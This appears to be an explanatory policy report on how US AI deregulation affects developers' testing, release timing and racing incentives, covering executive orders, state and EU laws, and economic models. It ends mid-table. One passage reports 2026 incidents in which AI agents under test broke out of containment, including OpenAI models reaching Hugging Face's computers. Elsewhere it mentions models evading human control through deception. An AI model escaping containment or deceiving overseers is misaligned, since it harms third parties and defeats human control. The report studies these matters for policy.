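# How deregulation could affect safety practices, release timing and incentives at AI developers

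## Federal oversight of AI developers and what was removed

AI deregulation in the United States means removing or weakening the legal duties of companies that build AI systems. The debate is mostly about frontier developers, the small group of companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. A law can require such a company to tell the government what it is building, test a model for dangerous abilities, or hold the model back until an official approves it. Supporters of deregulation argue that American companies need the freedom to move fast to compete with foreign rivals. Opponents expect companies to test less and release sooner once the law requires less of them.

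Who is right depends partly on what the law required of developers before deregulation. Congress has not passed a statute requiring frontier developers to test their models or get a license. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. The history of this oversight begins in October 2023.

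### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of the order's 36 pages give instructions to agencies (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, therefore classifies the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Section 4.2 is the part that mattered to developers.

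Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. This definition is hard to apply to a model nobody has tested yet, so in practice the trigger was computing power. Until Commerce set new criteria, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters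 had to report those as well.

A company above the line owed the government three kinds of information:

- its current and planned training work, with the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and what the company had done about the results.

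The confusion in later accounts comes from the red-team results. Biden tied them to testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body inside the Commerce Department, was to write. Until the guidance existed, a company had to include "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other dangers. This meant that a company had to report every such test it ran, but it broke no rule if it ran none. Section 4.2 also did not require developers to wait for a reply before releasing a model, and no official had the power to block a release.

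So the order imposed a duty to report. It did not impose a duty to test or a duty to wait for approval.

Some officials described the new disclosure requirement as more than a duty to report. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told a reporter that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar (Carrier Management, 2024). A reader could easily conclude that AI systems needed a safety clearance before release. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, was closer to the requirement's text when she called it "a survey" that obliged companies to share their safety data so that her department could review it. She did not say what the government might do with the answers, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The White House's summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI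 Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), also accurately said that companies were compelled to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

The authority to require reports came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for the national defense. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September, its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed making the reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the Bureau by email of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order. The company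 would have had 30 days to answer, 14 more to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything still unclear. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop. The Bureau would have kept the answers confidential.

No developer could have broken the reporting rule by testing badly or by launching when it chose. The rule would still have put pressure on developers to test, arguably enough to amount to a duty. A company that told the Bureau every quarter that it had run no biological-weapons tests would expect awkward questions, and the Bureau wrote that it wanted the results to judge whether "adequate safeguards" against theft and misuse were in place. That pressure might have grown over time.

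The duty was also narrow. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The rule was meant for the next generation of models. The Bureau put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, which for 15 companies would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, the date of the copy used for AGORA's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Biden left office two months later without a final version.

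There was no federal testing mandate before the repeal, so the loss of one cannot explain any drop in developers' testing after January 2025. The repeal could still have affected testing indirectly. Developers no longer had to expect officials to read their results, and they had less reason to fear that a reporting duty would become stricter.

### Three meanings of deregulation

People use "deregulation" to mean at least three things. Repeal cancels a legal duty. Replacement substitutes a voluntary promise for a duty that existed or might have been imposed. Preemption overrides state law with federal law, so states can no longer impose their own duties. After a repeal, a company may do as it likes, while under a voluntary scheme it has made a public promise and may face consequences for breaking it. Preemption has no immediate effect on a company unless a state already had a rule the company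 would rather not follow.

The federal record since January 2025 contains repeal and voluntary promises. It also contains several attempts at preemption, none of which Congress has enacted.

| Date | Step | Kind | Effect on developers' legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Repeal | Ended the order behind the reporting duty |
| June 3, 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | New mandate for an agency | None; its agreements were voluntary before and after |
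| July 2025 | Senate strips a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Preemption, attempted | None |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy statement | None |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Preemption, attempted | None directly |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review | None binding |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary promise | None enforceable |

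### The repeal and the renamed institute

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office and did not replace it that day. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which lists 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Its opening paragraphs cite diversity programs, border policy and climate policy as reasons for the revocations, but give no reason that concerns AI. The next morning, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) that large labs such as Google and OpenAI had faced reporting requirements under Biden's order. He predicted that any successor would focus less on safeguards and more on speeding development.

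The revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the old order. Trump told two of his policy councils to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The Defense Production Act also remained law, so a later president could use it to send out the same survey.

Biden's Commerce Department had created the U.S. AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models. On June 3, 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick's language was hostile to regulation, and he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the tasks the department listed were milder. CAISI, which stayed inside NIST, would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations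 of capabilities that might endanger national security, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and help resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

Lutnick shifted the institute's purpose away from safety in the broad sense and toward security and competitiveness. This did not remove a duty from developers, because the institute had never been able to make a company hand over a model. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release, were voluntary. They did not cover every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and they did not provide for telling the public about the tests. For more than sixteen months after the repeal,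 agreements of this kind were the main way federal officials could examine an unreleased model.

### The campaign against state laws

With the federal duty gone, the administration and its allies in Congress turned to state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, Republicans put a moratorium on such laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. About three weeks later, on July 23, the White House published its AI Action Plan. McDermott's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), a law firm's client alert, described the plan's goals as nonbinding. The plan was less restrictive of states than the moratorium. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, it said that federal AI money should not go to states whose "burdensome" rules would waste it, but that the federal government should not interfere with states' "prudent laws". The Institute for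 Law & AI welcomed this as a wise rejection of the moratorium's "maximalist position".

Trump took a sharper tone five months later in Executive Order 14365, published on December 16 (Federal Register, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 state ones and told his officials to act against state laws in the meantime. The Attorney General was to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider limiting their discretionary grants to states that did not enact such laws or agreed not to enforce them.

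Commerce's list had to include state laws that might force developers "to disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment. Reporting is the core of the state safety statutes, so this clause raised a constitutional argument against them. Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

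Executive Order 14365 did not void any state law, because a president cannot do that by order. Under the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized can override a state law, and a court can strike one down if it finds it unlawful. The order directed officials to pursue each of these routes, including by drafting a bill for Congress, and exempted some subjects from the bill, such as child safety. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. It was still a proposal that July, when it was copied into AGORA for the entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

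The orders and plans may have had effects even without legal force. A legislator in a poor state who wants broadband money has a reason not to pursue an AI bill, and a company that expects preemption has a reason to delay spending on compliance. These would be effects of attempted deregulation, however, and are harder to observe than the repeal of a rule.

### Voluntary review and the Accord

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before they share it more widely. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the order does not impose licensing or mandatory clearance.

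The other voluntary instrument is shorter and broader. On September 29, 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a report that treats the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. The law firm's summary in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out four layers of control that each company promised to adopt:

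1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, both for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and to stop a model from hacking or otherwise gaining access to systems it should not reach.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they do not.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

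The Accord asks for much more than Biden's order, which did not require companies to hire an auditor or form a board committee. But the Accord is voluntary, whereas the Commerce Department's survey was a legal demand. The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring also notes that Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar set of companies in July and September 2023, before he signed his order. The federal government has thus returned to voluntary commitments, though they are more detailed than the 2023 ones.

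The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some. According to the broadcaster CNA, each company has until December 31, 2026 to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees "will aim to" meet by that date to review compliance.

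The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against beyond a company's own policy. The White House statement, as reported, mentions no penalty for a missed deadline, and Semafor's report, excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the Accord "nonbinding". Still, the dates make the promises easier to check, and by February 2027 outsiders should be able to tell which of the six have an auditor.

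The Accord and the June order are only loosely a replacement for what was repealed. They came well over a year after the repeal, and neither restores the mandatory reporting to the Commerce Department that the repeal ended. They look more like an alternative to the laws that Congress and the states might otherwise write.

### The law that remained

Several state AI laws already exist. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of legislation that requires transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. Federal deregulation did not remove these duties, which are stricter for frontier developers than anything in Executive Order 14110.

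California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these larger developers must publish and follow its own safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state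 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California lets each company decide what to promise and then makes the promise enforceable. A developer breaks the law if it quietly skips a test listed in its framework, but it may well be in compliance if it never listed the test, so long as it has covered the topics in the statute. The rule is therefore better at preserving existing safety practices than at improving them.

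New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but the deadline for reporting a safety incident is shorter, at 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds safety audits, in which someone other than the developer checks whether the developer did what it claimed. In October 2026, California also enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

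The European Union's AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models there. It imposes binding obligations on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, which an AFP report in Aletihad (2026) contrasted with the American approach the day after Trump signed the June order. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or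 recall a model.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a European fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, while the fine for a California violation is at most $1 million. Of the regimes described here, the European one also has the clearest requirement to test. The EU, California and New York all let a developer release a model without prior approval once it has completed the required paperwork, and the authorities act afterward.

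Seven months after the federal government dropped its reporting rule, American frontier developers with European customers came under a legal duty to evaluate their largest models. If such a company kept testing through 2025 and 2026, that alone does not show whether it did so by choice.

### The position in December 2026

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their vote. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, so new state AI laws may come sooner than a federal one.

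The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. It shares many elements with the Accord and the state laws, including internal risk management, corporate governance and independent outside evaluation, but would make them duties under federal law. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement.

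Trahan's most consequential change would let states keep rules stricter than the federal one. Federal law can act as a ceiling, which displaces even stricter state rules, or as a floor, which displaces only weaker ones. Trump's December 2025 order pointed toward a ceiling, with a light national standard that would override conflicting state laws. Trahan's rewrite would set a floor, so the Illinois audit rule would survive if it were stricter than its federal counterpart, and states could keep adding their own duties. Some outside groups want stronger federal powers. The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. No federal order since 2023 has claimed that power over frontier developers in general.

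Trahan's bill is far from certain to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and the Democrats will have 56, so she will need Republican votes. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him will take two-thirds of both houses. That is 290 votes in a full House, where the Democrats hold about 259. Trahan will also have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, because H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in January.

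## When removing a rule changes a release date

Supporters and opponents of deregulation mostly agree that developers will release models sooner if the government requires less of them. President Trump wants faster releases, which his critics fear. His administration set out to remove what it saw as obstacles to AI innovation, including burdensome rules, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and foreign AI laws. Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June 2026 order because, he said, he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership, according to the Hoover Institution.

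Getting from less oversight to an earlier release takes three premises:

1. Complying with the rule delayed the launch.
2. The developer would not have waited that long of its own accord.
3. Nothing else makes the developer wait once the rule is gone.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, although the release may still come early for some other reason.

A rule delays a launch only if the developer must finish complying before release. Biden's reporting requirement had no such condition, so repealing it cannot have led to earlier launches by ending a waiting period.

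Suppose a law requires four weeks of testing and a developer had planned six. The law is slack for that developer, meaning it requires no more than the company would do anyway, so repealing it wouldn't change the release date. The same law is binding for a developer that had planned two weeks, so repeal could let it release sooner. Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a rule is binding by looking at how long companies test under it. If most test for exactly four weeks, the rule is probably binding, and if most test for much longer, it is probably slack.

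Even a binding rule may have a substitute. An American developer with European customers would still have to evaluate its largest models under the EU's AI Act if every American rule disappeared. Courts can also be a substitute, and there is some evidence of this from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes, with the strictest testing for Class III. The economist Parker Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved a type of device down a class. His brief for the Cato Institute (2023) lists spinal implants and contact lenses, which went from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing and hospital beds, which went from Class II to Class I, where no testing is required. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), Rogers found that companies brought out more and better products afterward and that severe adverse events did not increase. These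 events fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability. Rogers thinks that technical standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review before sale.

These findings may not carry over to AI. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) explains that American law protects Class III devices, and to a lesser extent some Class II devices, from lawsuits over their design. When a device moved down a class, its manufacturer lost that protection but also escaped the testing. Biden's order gave AI developers no such protection, so its repeal did not expose them to new lawsuits. Rogers also studied established products, and in a slide presentation of the work calls the case for regulating in advance compelling for high-risk, radical technologies, a description that fits a frontier model better than a hospital bed.

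### A model of the release date

Some simple mathematics shows when a repeal changes the date. The figures are illustrative and describe no real company.

A developer has finished training a model and tests it for t weeks before release. Each week costs the developer c in lost lead over its rivals. The chance that the released model causes serious harm starts at p and falls as testers find and fix problems, so that after t weeks it is p·exp(−rt). The number r measures how fast testing works: at r = 0.25, each week removes about 22 percent of the risk that remains. If the harm happens, the developer itself loses B, through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. Its total expected cost is

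c·t + p·B·exp(−rt).

Another week of testing pays for itself as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than c. The developer stops when the two are equal, that is, when r·p·B·exp(−rt) = c. Solving for t gives the best testing time:

t* = (1/r)·ln(r·p·B/c).

If this is negative, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, so the developer releases at once. A legal minimum of m weeks changes the decision only when m is greater than t*. The developer then tests for exactly m weeks, and a repeal shortens testing by m − t* weeks.

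Suppose p is 10 percent, r is 0.25 and B is $4 billion. Testing at first lowers the expected loss at a rate of $100 million a week (0.25 × 10 percent × $4 billion). If a week's delay costs $20 million, the ratio inside the logarithm is 5 and the developer tests for about 6.4 weeks, so repealing a four-week minimum doesn't change the release date. If a week's delay costs $60 million, the same repeal cuts testing from four weeks to about two.

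| Cost of a week's delay (c) | Testing under a four-week minimum | Testing after repeal | Chance of serious harm, before and after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 6.4 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 2.0%, unchanged |
| $60 million | 4 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 3.7%, then 6.0% |
| $100 million | 4 weeks | None | 3.7%, then 10% |

The rule starts to bind when a week's delay costs more than about $37 million. The same company could be above or below that figure at different times, depending on how close its rivals are to a launch. The developer's own loss also affects whether the rule binds. If a week's delay costs $20 million, halving B to $2 billion would bring the best time down to about 3.7 weeks, and the rule would bind where it hadn't before.

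The reasoning comes from software engineering. Goel and Okumoto worked out when a company should stop testing a program and ship it, given that faults usually cost more to fix after release than during testing. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), they found that if testing or delay is expensive enough, the cheapest policy is not to test at all.

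### Harm that falls on other people

So far the developer has counted only its own loss. If a model helps someone attack a hospital network, most of the damage falls on patients and the hospital. Economists call this part of the harm an external cost, and a company that ignores it will stop testing too soon.

Suppose that the total harm is $40 billion and the developer bears a tenth of it, or $4 billion. With c at $20 million, the formula gives 6.4 weeks of testing based on the developer's share and about 15.6 weeks based on the total harm. The longer testing period reduces the chance of harm at release from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A four-week minimum has no effect on this developer, which would test for longer anyway, but it is far below what the public would want. If repealing a rule changes nothing, the rule may simply have been too weak to matter.

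When delay costs the developer $60 million a week, the rule does delay the release. Repealing it saves the developer about $117 million in delay costs and adds about $93 million to its expected losses, leaving it roughly $25 million better off. The expected loss to everyone else rises by about $840 million.

Private and public interests also diverge in other formal models. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that expose themselves and others to cyberattack by deploying AI. A planner who weighs everyone's losses solves the same problem as the firm but with a larger loss term, and may choose not to deploy at all when the firm would. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), either of two developers can cause a catastrophe that ruins both. Even a developer that fully accounts for its own expected losses deploys too early for society, because it ignores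 the other developer's losses.

Delay also has an external cost, which the 15.6-week figure doesn't include. People who would have used the model to write software or look for a drug have to wait. The June 2026 post *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* counts this lost progress as a real cost of regulation, but argues that the reduction in extinction risk justifies it. If each week of delay costs the public $80 million on top of the developer's $20 million, the best testing time falls to about 9.2 weeks. At $180 million it falls to 6.4 weeks, which is what the developer would choose for itself. Above $180 million, the developer tests for longer than is best for society.

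At $180 million, the developer bears a tenth of the cost of delay, just as it bears a tenth of the harm, so external harm alone does not show that companies release too early. They do so only if the ratio of external harm to the company's own loss exceeds the ratio of the public's cost of delay to the company's. This seems likely for a disaster on the scale that safety researchers worry about, but it is less obvious for a modest chatbot upgrade. Some of c is also not a loss to society, since customers who leave a late developer may go to a rival, and this pushes the best date later again.

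### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that the developer knows p before it tests. Developers test largely to find out how dangerous a model is. With the original figures, a developer that believes the starting risk is 2 percent or lower will not test at all, so it will not find out if the true figure is 10 percent. A minimum testing period guards against this mistake, a benefit the formula leaves out.

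The assumption that risk falls steadily with testing is also optimistic. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) bases the same curve for ordinary software on the assumptions that failures come from faults remaining in the program and that engineers start finding and removing the cause of each failure as soon as it appears. AI developers may find a dangerous behavior and not know how to remove it. They would then learn more about the risk from further weeks of testing without lowering it much.

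A lab can also release a model in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to study the release of models that are good at finding software flaws. In the game, a lab decides how long to restrict a new model to defenders, such as software companies, before attackers can use it too. The lab weighs the benefit to defenders against what it loses by delaying. Defenders need a head start because they must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only a working exploit. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. Delaying general release can therefore prevent harm even if nobody uses the time to test the model. The paper's estimate of the best length for the head start is less certain,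 because it relies on a panel of language models to estimate each side's abilities.

A head start is worth less if attackers can soon get the same capability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), gives the chance that defenders are ready in time as

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish preparing, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute and τ the length of the delay. Suppose that defenders need four weeks on average and the developer waits eight. If attackers would need 12 weeks on average to find a substitute, the defenders are ready first about 70 percent of the time. If attackers would need only two weeks, the figure is about 33 percent. As substitutes become available almost at once, the best delay shrinks to nothing. A rule that binds one developer may therefore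 protect the public very little if its rivals are close behind and free to release.

Waiting also preserves a choice. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers a case where people learn about a technology both by developing it and by letting time pass, and cannot undo what they have developed. Holding back lets them stop later if they learn that the technology is too dangerous. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

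### Changes that leave the date alone

Repealing a rule can change a developer's behavior without changing its release date. The developer may test less thoroughly in the same amount of time, perhaps by hiring fewer outside testers or dropping the slowest experiments. In the model, this lowers r. If r falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and the developer still tests for 6.4 weeks, the chance of harm at release rises from 2 percent to 3.8 percent, an increase that could not be detected from launch dates.

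A developer can also release a safer model earlier. If it doubles r to 0.5 by automating its tests, it would choose to release after about 4.6 weeks, almost two weeks sooner, with a remaining risk of 1 percent. Release dates alone are therefore poor evidence of whether a model is more or less safe.

A company can also run the same tests as before but share the results with fewer people. Biden's order mainly affected this kind of disclosure. Less disclosure does no immediate harm to users, but it makes it harder for officials and customers to notice when testing gets worse. It may also lower B if people cannot tell a careless developer from a careful one.

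Finally, the model assumes that all the risk comes after release, which incidents in the summer of 2026 showed is wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, that July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house when they broke out of their closed system and got into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents (LawAI, 2026). A rule that only delays release does not reduce the risk from a model that its developer is already running internally, and a longer testing period adds some risk if the developer cannot contain what it tests. A repeal could likewise weaken a company's internal security without changing any release date.

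### When a weak rule lowers safety

A slack rule is harmless when a single company builds a product, but it can do harm when two companies build it in turn. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows this with a game in which a developer makes a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes.

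In the game, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. The specialist sees this and decides how much to add, but cannot take anything away. The product's revenue rises with both safety and performance, and the two companies split it in agreed shares. If either company walks away at its turn, neither earns anything. Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies care only about profit, that they can predict each other's choices, and that anyone who stays in the market obeys the rules. In the cases they solve, costs rise with the square of investment, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

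The simpler model in a draft that Laufer and colleagues released in March 2025 considers only safety. If revenue equals the product's final safety level, the two companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds, then without regulation each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns a profit of 0.1875 (half of 0.5, minus 0.25 squared).

Now the regulator sets a minimum for the specialist only.

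| Minimum for the specialist's product | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A minimum of 0.40 is lower than the safety the two companies reached without any rule, yet it makes the product less safe. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even if the developer invests nothing. In that case the developer still collects half of 0.40, which is 0.20 at no cost and more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist does all the work for a profit of only 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. The developer therefore cuts its investment by 0.25, while the specialist raises its own by only 0.15.

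At 0.30, the strategy is not worthwhile because half of 0.30 is less than 0.1875. At 0.60, the rule requires more than the market did, and safety rises even though the developer leaves most of the work to the specialist. The rule backfires only between 0.375 and 0.50.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to food safety. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and suppliers have no duties, suppliers may relax their own checks.

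This result is a proof about a game-theoretic model, and Laufer and colleagues say they have measured nothing about existing AI laws. They prove that with quadratic costs, some backfiring rule exists whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. The effect persists when the companies bargain over their shares of the revenue, but in simulations of that bargaining, the backfiring rules occupy a narrow range and reduce safety only modestly. The game also has just one developer. With several, a specialist could buy from one that had invested in safety, and this competition might weaken the effect.

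Repeal can raise or lower safety, depending on which rule is removed. In this case, removing the specialist's 0.40 minimum would raise safety from 0.40 to 0.50. A regulator could get the same improvement by keeping that minimum and also requiring the developer to add 0.25. The developer would have added exactly that much in an unregulated market, so an official who looked only at the developer would think the requirement had no effect and see no harm in repealing it. But if the official repealed it and kept the specialist's minimum, the developer would add nothing and safety would fall back to 0.40.

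Repealing a rule can also hurt the companies it constrains. If the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.30 and the specialist's finished product to reach 0.60, each company adds 0.30 and earns 0.21, more than either earned without regulation. Without the rule, neither would invest that much on the other's promise to do the same, because each would earn more by breaking its own.

Laufer and colleagues found no backfiring when a rule applies to the developer alone, so their result doesn't support repealing duties like those in Biden's order or California's SB 53, which fall on the companies that train models. Preemption is more worrying on this account, because the bill that Trump called for in December 2025 would leave state laws on some subjects in place. If Congress overrode the states' duties on developers but kept rules for particular uses, specialists would still have to meet a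 minimum level of safety and developers would not. The comparison is loose, because SB 53 does not set such a minimum.

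## Competition between developers and the pressure to release

How much a developer loses by delaying a release for a week depends in practice on what its rivals are doing, although this report has so far treated the loss as fixed. A developer loses little by waiting while its rivals are also testing, but if they launch in the meantime, it may lose customers, researchers and investors to them.

Suppose that a week's delay costs the developer in the earlier example $20 million if its main rival tests for as long as it does, and $60 million if the rival plans to launch early. The formula gives 6.4 weeks of testing in the first case and about two weeks in the second. If the rival faces the same costs, both companies could end up testing for 6.4 weeks or both for about two, and neither would gain by changing its testing time alone. The competition is a race in the sense that each developer gains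 less from caution when its rivals hurry. A rule that slows one company therefore also changes the cost of waiting for the others.

### A formal model of the race

An early model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
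- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e.

The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that e might be below 1 because coming first may not be worth much, or because a disaster might wreck an economy that every firm depends on.

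Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing to a safe rival. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, that is, when s·e/μ = 1/n. This gives

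s = μ/(e·n),

or full safety if μ is at least e·n. Five teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 would choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Knowledge changes these choices. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(e·n − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. It needs only enough speed to make chasing it unattractive, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

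| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
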